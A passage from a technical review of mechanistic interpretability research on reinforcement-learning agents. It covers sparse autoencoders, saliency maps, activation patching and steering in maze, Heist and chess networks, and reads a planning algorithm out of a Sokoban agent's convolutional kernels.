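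To measure coverage, Tan and colleagues grouped all features that were at least 80% precise for a concept. For the choice of bucket, at least one feature in the group was active every time the concept applied. But when any feature in the group was active, the concept applied only 51% of the time, because the group combined the false positives of all its features. The autoencoder was also trained to predict the agent's move, so it is unsurprising that some features track the move. Tan and colleagues analysed saved activations, so their results don't show whether the agent uses these features.

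### How features depend on the recorded states

Like other evidence from activations, features found in this way depend on which states the researcher recorded, and the number of states can matter too. A t-SNE map, a common way to display activations, places states with similar activations close together. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, made such maps from nearly 25,000 CoinRun states. Halving the number of states rearranged the map, and so did changing the random seed. Their more stable alternative is a module that trains together with the agent and feeds back into it, so it can't be used on an already trained agent.

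The way activations enter the autoencoder also matters. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) dispute an earlier finding by Swann and colleagues about robot controllers that take camera images and written instructions. Swann and colleagues found that at most one feature in ten was general, and most were active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. They gave their autoencoder the average of all the activation vectors for a camera frame. Ahmed and colleagues encoded each vector separately, chose labels by a fixed rule, and kept only those that still held in new episodes. They then forced single features to a high value while the controller ran. For 12 of 14 labels about motion, the share of steps in which the arm moved as labelled rose from at most 25% to at least 92%.

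In a small enough environment, a researcher can avoid sampling states. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) uses a model checker, a program that checks whether a safety property holds in the states that a policy can reach. It runs the policy's network on the relevant states and computes the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons. These correlations form a graph, and standard algorithms find tightly connected groups in it and rank neurons by their connections. The results therefore don't depend on which states happened to come up in play. However, two neurons may be active together because they share an input, even if neither affects the other.

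### Several stories from one map

A saliency map is an attribution drawn on the input image, highlighting the parts that most affect the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* used these maps to study what strong agents attend to and whether they act for the right reasons. In 2020, Atrey and colleagues objected that one map can support several explanations of the same agent's behavior.

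In the CoinRun agent, for example, coins had positive attributions, but this didn't show that the agent was after the coin, because the coin was always at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the network that Hilton and colleagues had published ran past it to the end of the level. In Langosco and colleagues' own similar agent, the coin mostly lost its positive attribution once it was out of place. The attributions alone don't show whether the network failed to recognise the coin there or recognised it but gave it less weight.

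Hilton and colleagues warned that even the sign of an attribution can mislead. Suppose the value should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view, where there is always both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Its estimates would be about the same, but in the second case the wall's negative attribution would wrongly suggest that seeing the wall is bad for the agent. Their label for the buzzsaw feature has better support, because the agent hit buzzsaws far more often after they edited the feature out of the weights.

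Autoencoder features raise a similar problem. Researchers usually select a feature by observing when it is active, then use it by changing its value. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), on language models, points out that when a feature is active can fail to predict what changing it will do. Two models can behave identically on all natural inputs and still respond differently when researchers shift their activations in a direction that those inputs never produce.

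### From a list of features to a computation

Researchers usually test what a feature does by ablating it. DuPlessie found a feature that was strongest when Ms. Pac-Man was leaving the bottom-right corner with a power-up. Removing it raised the network's scores for moving down and right, so the feature had been steering the agent away from a corner it had already cleared. Ablation shows how a feature affects the output, but not how the network computes the feature.

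A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the input of a block of the network and learns to predict the block's output, so its features represent steps of the computation. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained transcoders on Leela Chess Zero, an open chess network in the tradition of AlphaZero. They used a similar sparse replacement for the attention layers, which move information between squares. Three chess players rated how consistent the activations of features and neurons were, from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, and the network's own neurons averaged 2.05.

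The researchers then linked features by removing one and measuring how later features and the chosen move changed. In their main example, White can give checkmate by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture a higher one. Removing a feature that detects White's pawn on g2 raised the probability of checkmate to 90.6%, and taking the pawn itself off the board raised it to 91.7%. This close match is good evidence that the feature represents that pawn.

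Lin and colleagues explain the error as excessive caution, with the network overrating the pawn's importance for defense. The evidence for the steps in between is weaker. Weakening a feature for queen exchanges, one of the proposed links, raised the probability of checkmate by 3.6 percentage points, and copying a threat feature to another square lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Both effects are in the predicted direction but small compared with a jump of 62 points, so most of the route from the pawn to the decision remains unexplained.

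## Patching and steering activations

Ablation tests an activation by removing it. Activation patching, also called resampling, replaces it with the value the network computed for a different input. If an agent is in maze A but some of its channels hold their values from maze B, any change in its moves comes from the information those channels carry about maze B. Steering uses values that researchers construct to push behaviour in a chosen direction. The probe vectors that redirected the Sokoban network are one example.

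### Channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues used both methods on the maze agent in 2023. They moved the cheese around a maze and looked at the 128 channels about halfway through the network. They picked out by eye 11 channels in which positive values followed the cheese, appearing at the matching point on the 16×16 grid.

They then replaced all 11 channels with values from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if the walls differ. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved. They checked the agent's most likely move at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Over 200 mazes, that move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched.

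The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's position. The 40% is harder to judge because moving the cheese might not change the agent's move. Both positions may lie along the same corridor, or the agent may be heading for the corner anyway.

A second measurement gave weaker support. It averages the change in the agent's move probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes.

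| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the cheese's position changed, but most of their effect remained when it didn't. Mini and colleagues suggest that the channels they picked may affect the agent's moves more than most channels do, and that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

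### Redirecting the agent with one activation

The study's best-known result came from setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and leaving the other 32,767 unchanged. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This didn't work for every location, and the researchers had tuned the size of the edit by hand on one maze.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square of a maze in turn, and computed a normalised path probability:

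P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(1/n)

Here p₁ to p_n are the probabilities of the n moves on the shortest path from the start to the target. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one such path. On 13×13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 after editing channel 55 alone and 0.695 after setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0.

These numbers can be much higher than the agent's success rate. On a ten-move path, for example, the agent might give the right move a probability of 95% at nine steps but only 2% at a fork. P would then be about 0.65, although the agent would follow the whole path only about 1% of the time. P is more useful for comparing interventions, and putting real cheese on the target square gave a higher P than either edit.

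Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to target, but the edited agent was still more likely to take the path to them than the unmodified agent was.

### The cheese vector

Mini and colleagues also found a way to edit the network without choosing channels. With the mouse on its starting square, they ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

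V = A(m, c, start) − A(m, none, start)

A(m, c, s) stands for the 32,768 activations when the maze is m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is at s. The difference V is the cheese vector. As the mouse moved through the maze, they added a multiple of it at every step:

A′(m, c, s) = A(m, c, s) + αV

When α = −1 and the mouse is on the starting square, the result is exactly A(m, none, start), so the agent must act as if there were no cheese. On any other square the terms don't cancel, and only an experiment can show whether the vector still works.

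In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the agent moved towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding it (α = +1) had no effect on that probability, and other values of α made little difference. Replacing the vector with random numbers of similar size made the agent's moves incoherent, so the result depends on the vector's direction.

Further examples suggest that subtracting the vector hides cheese at a specific location from the agent. In some mazes, subtracting it had the same effect as removing the cheese, though in a few it did not. A vector computed in one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first. This would explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the agent can already see the cheese and a stronger signal at the same place would give the later layers no new information.

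### The top-right vector

Turner, who supervised the project, derived a second vector, this one for the top-right corner. In many mazes the mouse can't reach the extreme top-right square. Turner opened a path to that square in a copy of a maze, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the copy.

Adding this vector drew the agent to the top-right corner, even in mazes where it had previously stopped at a dead end nearby. Subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there, and Turner could not explain why. The vector often worked in other mazes, although a vector taken from a small maze sent the agent to the middle of a larger maze. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

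Both asymmetries would make sense if the later layers respond to each signal only within a limited range. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(t), where t is the strength of a signal for an open path to the corner, and t is 0 in an ordinary maze. Adding 1 raises the unit's output to 1, but subtracting 1 leaves it at 0. The cheese signal would be at the other end of its range, where a further increase has no effect. If this conjecture is right, the agent's usual attraction to the top right does not depend on the signal that Turner found.

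The cheese vector method also works on other networks. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 agents, varying the region of the corner where the cheese could appear from 1×1 to 15×15. Turner tried the method on the others and judged the results by looking at example mazes. The agent trained on a 1×1 region never went out of its way for the cheese, so there was nothing to suppress. The 2×2 agent rarely did, so its result was ambiguous. The method worked on all the rest.

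### What the edits did not find

Real cheese redirected the agent better than edits to all 11 channels did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese that they had not found. That is plausible, but the edits may also have reproduced the real signal poorly, because they changed only one value in each channel and real cheese changes many.

More importantly, the cheese-tracking channels don't explain how the agent chooses between the cheese and the corner. They show where the cheese is, but the agent often ignores it. A separate analysis of the same network searched the last convolutional layer for the source of this misgeneralization. It compared two mazes that differed by one wall, which made the path to the cheese lead up in one and right in the other. The values in channel 121 differed greatly between the two mazes.

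When the cheese was in its training region, a sum above 30 in channel 121 meant that the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. When the cheese was elsewhere and the sum was still above 30, the path often led another way, but the mouse still went up about 95% of the time. Channel 73 worked the same way for moving right. In one sample of mazes with a high sum in that channel, the path to the cheese led right in only about a third of the mazes, and in the rest the path to the corner led right.

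Setting channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right raised the agent's rate of finding the cheese from 40% to 52%. This is good evidence that the channel makes the agent go up. It is weaker evidence about misgeneralization, because the route to the bottom right rarely leads up, so anything that discouraged upward moves would probably have helped. It is also unclear why the channel becomes active on the way to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

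### A goal or a belief?

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representations of a goal. When the work appeared, some readers asked whether the channels simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief without necessarily changing the agent's goal. Editing the belief would redirect the agent just as well as editing the goal.

Several results fit this reading. Subtracting the cheese vector resembles hiding the cheese, and the vector works only near the location where the cheese was. In the patching examples, the agent went to the location where the cheese had been in the maze that supplied the patched values if that location was close to the training corner. It ignored locations far from the corner, as it often ignores real cheese there. So the channels seem to supply a location, and something later in the network determines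 whether the agent goes there.

The researchers replied that any motivation must consist of simple operations, none of which looks like a motivation by itself. They defined "cheese-seeking motivation" as the part of the computation that draws the agent to a place that tracks the cheese, so changing the place changes the motivation. They also thought that different channels feed computations that favour going to the cheese under slightly different conditions, which would make the channels more than copies of one map. For example, edits to channel 42 worked in a smaller part of the maze than edits to channel 55.

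The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because someone who wants an agent to stop seeking cheese altogether gains little from making it mistaken about where the cheese is. One objection was that this kind of control would not scale, because a more capable agent might make complicated plans from a false belief, and it would be hard to predict which behaviour a given edit would produce. The researchers agreed on this point and said they were mainly interested in how such mechanisms are structured.

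The maze experiments cannot show whether a channel encodes a belief about the cheese's location or a goal, because the agent was only trained to approach the cheese. A better test would train an agent to approach the cheese in some mazes and avoid it in others, depending on a visible signal. If the channel encodes a belief, activating it at a square should attract the agent to that square in the first kind of maze and repel it in the second, whereas a channel that encodes a goal should attract the agent in both.

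### An agent with several targets

A later study used Heist, a game in which the agent has to know the locations of several objects while heading for only one. The agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers and tested it in a cross-shaped maze without locks, where it could go straight to any object. It still went for the blue key first 93% of the time.

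This network had no equivalent of the cheese channels. The same channels were active for every key and for the gem, but at different levels. The researchers instead added one number to every activation in a layer. Adding 4.8 in the fourth convolutional layer made the agent go for the green key in 94% of trials, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%. The agent could still find its way around. Steering it towards or away from a particular object, as in the cheese study, worked much less well.

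The researchers call their explanation for this spatial gating. Strongly negative values cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and these values rise towards zero as the agent collects each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. Adding a positive number makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. Spatial gating does not explain why subtracting a number leads the agent to the red key.

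In a more direct test, the researchers set the activations to zero in three of the four arms of the maze. The agent went to the remaining arm in every trial, and it still avoided the zeroed arms when the researchers shuffled the objects. This supports the idea that the negative values mark places to visit. Zeroing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to produce the effect.

Sparse autoencoders learned the same shared encoding as the channels, with no separate feature for each object. Setting a single autoencoder feature to different values could redirect the agent to different objects, just as it could with a single channel. Most of the values that worked were larger than almost all those the network produces in play, so these results show what the weights can respond to more than how the agent normally chooses. The test with zeros avoids this problem because zero is within the normal range.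 Most of the results come from one saved copy of one network, and details of individual channels changed over training.

### Attempts on larger agents

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a similar search in a 5-million-parameter transformer that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. The researchers used probes to look for representations of intermediate goals, then tried to redirect the agent by changing them. They had little success. They concluded that the agent has goal-dependent reflexes that can be partly redirected, but no long-range reasoning towards a goal that an edit could redirect. They had more success changing the weights.

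Steering has also worked on models that control robots, although these learned mainly by imitation. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons whose output weights favour words such as "fast" or "slow". They then held groups of these neurons at a fixed value while the robot worked. On ten simulated tasks, activating "fast" neurons made the arm move 28% further on average than activating "slow" ones. The method finds the neurons from their weights, without recorded activations.

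### Look-ahead in a chess network

Patching can also test whether an agent considers its future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies a transformer from Leela Chess Zero with 109 million parameters and 15 layers. The network learned from games that an earlier version played using search, but the researchers studied it without search, so it chose each move in a single pass. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so a researcher can patch one square at a time.

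They started from 900,000 chess puzzles with a single winning move. They kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller, weaker one did not, because such puzzles are more likely to require looking ahead. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The target of the first move is g6 and the target of the third is h4, counting each player's moves separately.

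For each puzzle, the researchers made a corrupted version with one small change, such as an extra piece. To disturb whatever the stronger network computes beyond simple rules of thumb, they chose changes that had a large effect on its move but little effect on the weaker network's. They then ran the stronger network on the original puzzle and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the corrupted version.

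They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In the tenth layer, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the targets of the first and third moves and the corrupted square, patching the square with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. This is a demanding comparison because it uses the largest of 61 effects in each puzzle.

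In later layers, the target of the first move became the most important square, so the information had apparently moved there. Each attention head assigns every pair of squares a weight that controls how much information moves between them. One head in the twelfth layer often gave a large weight to the flow from the third move's target to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

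Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers blocked information from flowing out of the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that would move there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. A probe that compares pairs of squares predicted the third move's target with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

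Together, these results are stronger evidence of look-ahead than any one alone. The probe shows that the future move can be read from the network's activations, patching shows that activations on that move's square affect the network's choice, and the attention experiments show a route by which the future move can influence the present decision. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Their selection of puzzles favours sacrifices, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent did not reply on the square of the first move. They also followed only one line of play, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives.

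### How far ahead, and how many lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer puzzles. Patching activations at the target square of the fifth move also affected the first move in most types of puzzle, with weaker evidence of the same effect for the seventh. The same head in the twelfth layer carried information back from these later moves. This head mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, and a different head mattered more in other lines.

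To test whether the network considers alternative lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which it was split about evenly between two first moves. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as expected if it weighs both continuations. But Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. A learned pattern that links a sacrifice on one square with a rook move to another square could produce some of the same effects.

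Lin and colleagues found further signs of separate lines in a newer Leela network. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they listed the 100 features whose removal most affected that move's probability. The two lists overlapped by 7% on average. This is partly because the network scores each move from the activations of the squares where the move starts and ends. When both moves started on the same square, the overlap rose to 14%.

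### When look-ahead loses

A network with a look-ahead mechanism may not play the move that the mechanism finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's final move-choosing step to the activations of earlier layers to see which move each layer would produce. In some puzzles, an intermediate layer yielded the winning move but the full network did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using the same kind of selection as Jenner and colleagues but without requiring the network to succeed.

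The network still showed signs of look-ahead. Patching the target square of the third move had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The network most often replaced a sacrifice with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

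To test this, they used gradients to find a direction in the activations that made the network give lower priority to reducing the opponent's threats, then steered the activations in that direction near the end of the network. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had failed without steering, but failed 129 that it had solved. Random directions helped much less.

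The result supports the idea that a preference for safety overrides the winning move. But with steering, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, which means the steering did more than remove an override. Puzzles reward sacrifices far more often than ordinary games do, so a general push towards bolder play would raise the score even where the network had never found the answer.

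## The Sokoban agent: from labelled channels to a planning algorithm in the kernels

A kernel between two unlabelled channels is nine numbers with no obvious meaning. But if a researcher knows that both channels mark squares from which a box will move right, and the kernel's only large weight is on the square to the left, the researcher can read the kernel as a rule: a box that will move right from one square will also move right from the next.

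In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used labels in this way to read part of a planning algorithm from the Sokoban agent's weights. A later version of the paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The agent's three ConvLSTM layers contain more than 36,000 kernels of 3×3 weights, so the researchers also needed the labels to decide which kernels to look at.

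### Labels for 96 channels

Each of the three layers passes on 32 channels, 96 in all. The researchers watched every channel while the agent played, guessed each channel's purpose, and sorted the channels into groups.

| Group | Channels | What an active square usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
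| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | The agent is here and will make this move next |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The agent's next move, repeated over the whole board |
| Entity | 8 | A target, or in some channels a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The box, agent and combined groups make up the 59 path channels, which leaves 37 others. Some channels mark a move with a strongly negative value instead of a positive one. Many represent the plan a square or two away from its true position, so the researchers determined each channel's offset before comparing it with the board.

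The researchers checked the labels by using linear regression to predict each channel's activations from 17 features, 5 describing the current board and 12 describing future moves. For box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 when the regression used only the current-board features. For agent-movement channels, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.13. For unlabelled channels, they were 0.40 and 0.16, so these channels also contain information about future moves, in a form the researchers could not name.

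### Clearing the stored plan

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing what they carry over from earlier moves should badly hurt the agent's performance. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the network on the previous observation with an empty memory and copied the result into a chosen group of channels. Those channels then held what the network could compute in a single step, but nothing from earlier in the game.

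| Channels cleared | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row controls for group size, since clearing 59 channels might do more damage than clearing 37 simply because there are more of them. With equal numbers, path channels still matter about four times as much. The 10.5% shows that the other channels also carry something useful from move to move. The experiment doesn't test individual labels, because it clears whole groups at once.

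### Two plans for one square

Boxes often cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The probes' labels covered only the next move at each square, but individual channels showed that the network also stores later moves.

The agent represents its upcoming moves in separate short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels, which cover moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. The accuracy measure is AUC, the chance that a square where the move will happen has a higher activation than a square where it won't. The short-term box channels had an AUC above 95% for the next ten steps, and the long-term channels approached 95% for later ones.

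Suppose one box will cross a square moving right, and another will later leave the same square moving down. The long-term "down" channel is active there well in advance, but the short-term "down" channel stays inactive until the first box has passed. This delay comes from the weights, through which the short-term "right" channel strongly inhibits a gate of the short-term "down" channel, keeping that gate shut. Once the first box has moved, the "right" activation disappears, the gate opens and the long-term "down" signal passes through to the short-term channel.

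### Are channels better handles than probes?

Taufeeque and colleagues had trained probes on the same network in 2024, so the two kinds of label can be compared. To edit the network with a probe, they made the smallest change to the activations h that raised the probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p · h) / (p · p)

Here p is the probe's list of weights. If the score is already at least α, nothing changes. The researchers then checked whether the box or the agent moved in the new direction.

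This worked in 49.3% of attempts for boxes, averaged over the alternative directions, compared with about 7% for the agent's own path. Many of the failures for boxes were pushes that would have left a box stuck against a wall, which the agent did not make. The researchers therefore added a more lenient score that counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. They later scored channel edits the same way, on 10,000 moves.

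| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Box probe | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Agent probe | 20.7% ± 0.7 |
| Next-action channels, local | 98.9% ± 0.4 |
| Next-action channels, pooled | 99.7% ± 0.2 |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that channels are more effective than probes. For boxes, the evidence is weak because the margins of error overlap (84.2% to 88.4% for the channels and 80.0% to 85.0% for the probe). The probe scores also come from hard levels, while the channel scores apparently come from medium ones. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the results for the agent's movements, where the gap exceeds the margins of error.

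Even there, the channels succeed only about half the time. The researchers point out that agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and they did not exclude the moves when it was. Including those moves should have lowered the probe's score too, so it doesn't explain the gap between the probe and the channels. One possible reason for the gap is that a probe can put weight on channels that correlate with a move without causing it, and editing those channels has little effect.

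The near-perfect scores for next-action channels are less impressive than they look, because these channels come at the end of the computation and changing them is close to changing the output.

### The arithmetic of a layer

To get from labels to an algorithm, the researchers had to deal with the gates of the ConvLSTM. Each layer computes four grids of numbers for every channel, called i, j, f and o. Each is a sum of convolutions over the encoder's output, the output of the layer below and the layer's own previous output, passed through a nonlinear function. The layer then updates its cell state c and its output h:

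c = f × c_previous + i × j

h = o × tanh(c)

The values of i and o lie between −1 and 1, and those of f and j between 0 and 1. The labels describe channels of h.

To avoid following every term, the researchers tested which ones they could drop by replacing each quantity with its average value at the start of every move. Replacing f lowered performance by 2.66%, and replacing the stored cell state lowered it by 21.28%. When they replaced i, j, o or h, the agent solved no levels. They then treated the old cell state as a constant, so that each layer's output depends mainly on i, j and o. The agent still remembers earlier moves under this simplification, because the previous h feeds into the gates.

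### From pixels to the first path segments

The plan starts in the merged 9×9 kernels mentioned earlier, which combine the encoder with the weights that follow it. The encoder's two consecutive 4×4 kernels act as one 7×7 kernel (4 + 4 − 1 = 7), and combining that with the 3×3 kernel that leads into a gate gives a 9×9 kernel (7 + 3 − 1 = 9).

The merged kernels are readable because every square of the board is a single coloured pixel. Green weights respond to the agent, brown weights to boxes and red weights to targets. In the kernels for box-movement channels, Taufeeque and colleagues found weights that activate the squares ahead of a box in the channel's direction and the squares leading up to a target. For example, the kernel for "box right" can mark the squares just to the right of a box and just to the left of a target.

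The plan therefore begins as unconnected segments at both ends of the route. Bush and colleagues had inferred this search from both ends by watching decoded routes grow, and here it is visible in the weights.

### A path on a small grid

The kernels between path channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels, join these segments. A straight-extension kernel continues a path by one square in the same direction, and a turning kernel passes activation from one direction's channel to another's. Both kinds extend paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

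A simplified example shows how this produces a route. Take four squares in a row, with a box on square 1 and a target directly below square 4. There are walls below squares 1 to 3 and to the right of square 4, and the agent has room to get behind the box. The box must go right three times and then down. Let R(x) be the activation for "a box will go right from square x", and D(x) the activation for "down". The encoder sets R(1) to 1 because of the box and D(4) to 1 because of the target, and keeps supplying these signals. On each pass, the other values follow the rule

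new R(x) = 0.8 × R(x − 1) + 0.8 × R(x + 1) + 0.4 × D(x + 1) − stop(x)

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. The first term extends a path forwards and the second extends it backwards. The third is a backward turn: if a box will go down from the next square, it may have got there by going right from this one. The stop term is 1 at square 4, where a wall blocks any push to the right, and 0 elsewhere.

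| Pass | R(1) | R(2) | R(3) | R(4) | D(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the first pass, R(2) gets 0.8 from the box's side and R(3) gets 0.4 from the target's side. On the second pass, R(3) gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.04, which the rule lowers to 1. The two segments have now met, and the active entries give the route: right, right, right, down.

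The numbers are invented, but the structure follows the paper. The agent's weights for straight extension are also larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. The stop term also has a counterpart in the agent. In one "box right" channel, the extension kernels added positive amounts to squares beyond the ends of the path, and the encoder and the channels that mark targets cancelled these with negative amounts.

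A 3×3 kernel can extend a path by only one square at a time. This may explain why the agent has 20 box-movement channels when four would cover the directions. With copies of these channels in all three layers, a path can grow by several squares before each move. On one 20×20 board, segments reached seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

### Turning back at a wall

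Paths often run into dead ends, so a planner must be able to abandon them. The agent does this with the same kernels, which carry both negative and positive values. If the rule above allowed negative values, a wall with an activation of −1 would send −0.8 to the square before it, cancelling the +0.8 arriving from an active square on the other side. On later passes, the loss of activation would spread further back along the path.

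Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20×20 board. A path grew backwards from the target to a junction where it could go straight on or turn. The straight kernels are stronger, so the path went straight on, turned at a wall, and hit a second wall. A gate was strongly negative at the second wall, and the negative values spread back towards the junction, weakening that branch. The other branch then grew from the junction until it met the path from the box.

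They then forced the activations near the second wall to be positive, and the agent drew a route straight through the wall instead of turning back. This is good evidence for the mechanism on one board.

For a broader test, they searched 512 levels for cases where a planned square lost more than half of its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square became negative. They then made the neighbour positive and checked whether the planned square still lost activation. This edit prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, with a margin of 5.0 points, but in only 48.9% of cases in short-term channels, with a margin of 3.3 points.

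The researchers say the lower figure arises because short-term channels also use negative values for other purposes, such as choosing between directions and avoiding pushes that would leave a box stuck. They expect filtering out those cases to raise the score, but they did not do so. The result is good evidence of backtracking in distant parts of the plan, but about half of the cases in the near part remain unexplained. The test also started from moments when the activation had already dropped, so it can't show how often backtracking leads the agent to a solution.

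### One direction at a time

When a box has two open routes from a square, the channels for "right" and "down" may both be active there, although the box can go only one way first. The kernels between short-term channels for different directions resolve this conflict. On average, each direction's channels strengthen themselves and weaken those for the other directions at the same square, an arrangement known as winner-takes-all.

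Suppose that on each pass a direction's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus the other direction's old value, with a minimum of 0. If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, their values are 0.40 and 0.15 after one pass, and 0.45 and 0 after two. The small initial lead of "down" has reduced "right" to 0, so "down" grows on each later pass.

Long-term channels do not take part, which is what allows a later move to wait at a square where a different move comes first.

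To test the mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, one down then right, the other right then down. Both routes were active at first, but within a couple of steps one had suppressed the other. When the researchers set the kernels between "box down" and "box right" to zero, both routes remained active. The result is clear, but it comes from one purpose-built level.

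### From the plan to a move

The network has to output the agent's next move, so further kernels convert box routes into agent movements. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it, so the kernel from one "box down" channel to an "agent down" channel copies the activation one square up. The agent-movement channels also have their own extension kernels, which add the agent's walk to the box.

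The local next-action channels then pick out the move planned for the agent's square. They combine the movement channels with a signal that marks that square, and each direction inhibits the others. Four pooled channels spread the result over the whole board, where the final block can read it.

After each move, the network uses the new picture of the board to remove the completed step from its plan. The merged encoder kernels for many path channels respond to the agent and to boxes with the opposite sign from the plan, so they cancel the activation for the step that the agent has just taken.

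### Why short routes usually win

The kernels suggest that the agent's path channels contain no preference for short routes, although training penalizes the agent 0.1 points per step. Paths grow from both ends at the same speed, so short routes connect sooner. The first route to connect grows strong and suppresses the rest.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with a level where one route from box to target took 13 squares and the other took 7. They wrote both routes into the starting activations, leaving each two squares short of the target. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with higher activation, and the agent chose it. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, the agent chose the shorter route.

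This evidence is valuable because nobody watching the agent play would expect it to prefer a route almost twice as long, yet the kernel account predicts when it will. But the researchers tried the experiment on only one level, and the activations they wrote in are unlikely to arise in ordinary play.

### Waiting for the plan to finish

If a planned path grows by only a limited number of squares per move, the agent needs more moves to finish a long plan. It often gets them by walking in a circle before it touches a box, although every step lowers its score. *Pacing outside the box*, the 2024 announcement of this work by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls this behaviour pacing.

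In the accompanying paper, Taufeeque and colleagues compared the steps of these circles with steps at the same times in other games. On hard levels, the plan that a probe read from the network was worse at the start of a circle, with an F1 score of 51, against 68 in the other games. The plan then improved faster during circles, by 0.96 points per step against 0.60. It also grew faster, by 2.03 squares per step against 1.37. When the researchers gave the agent six extra steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

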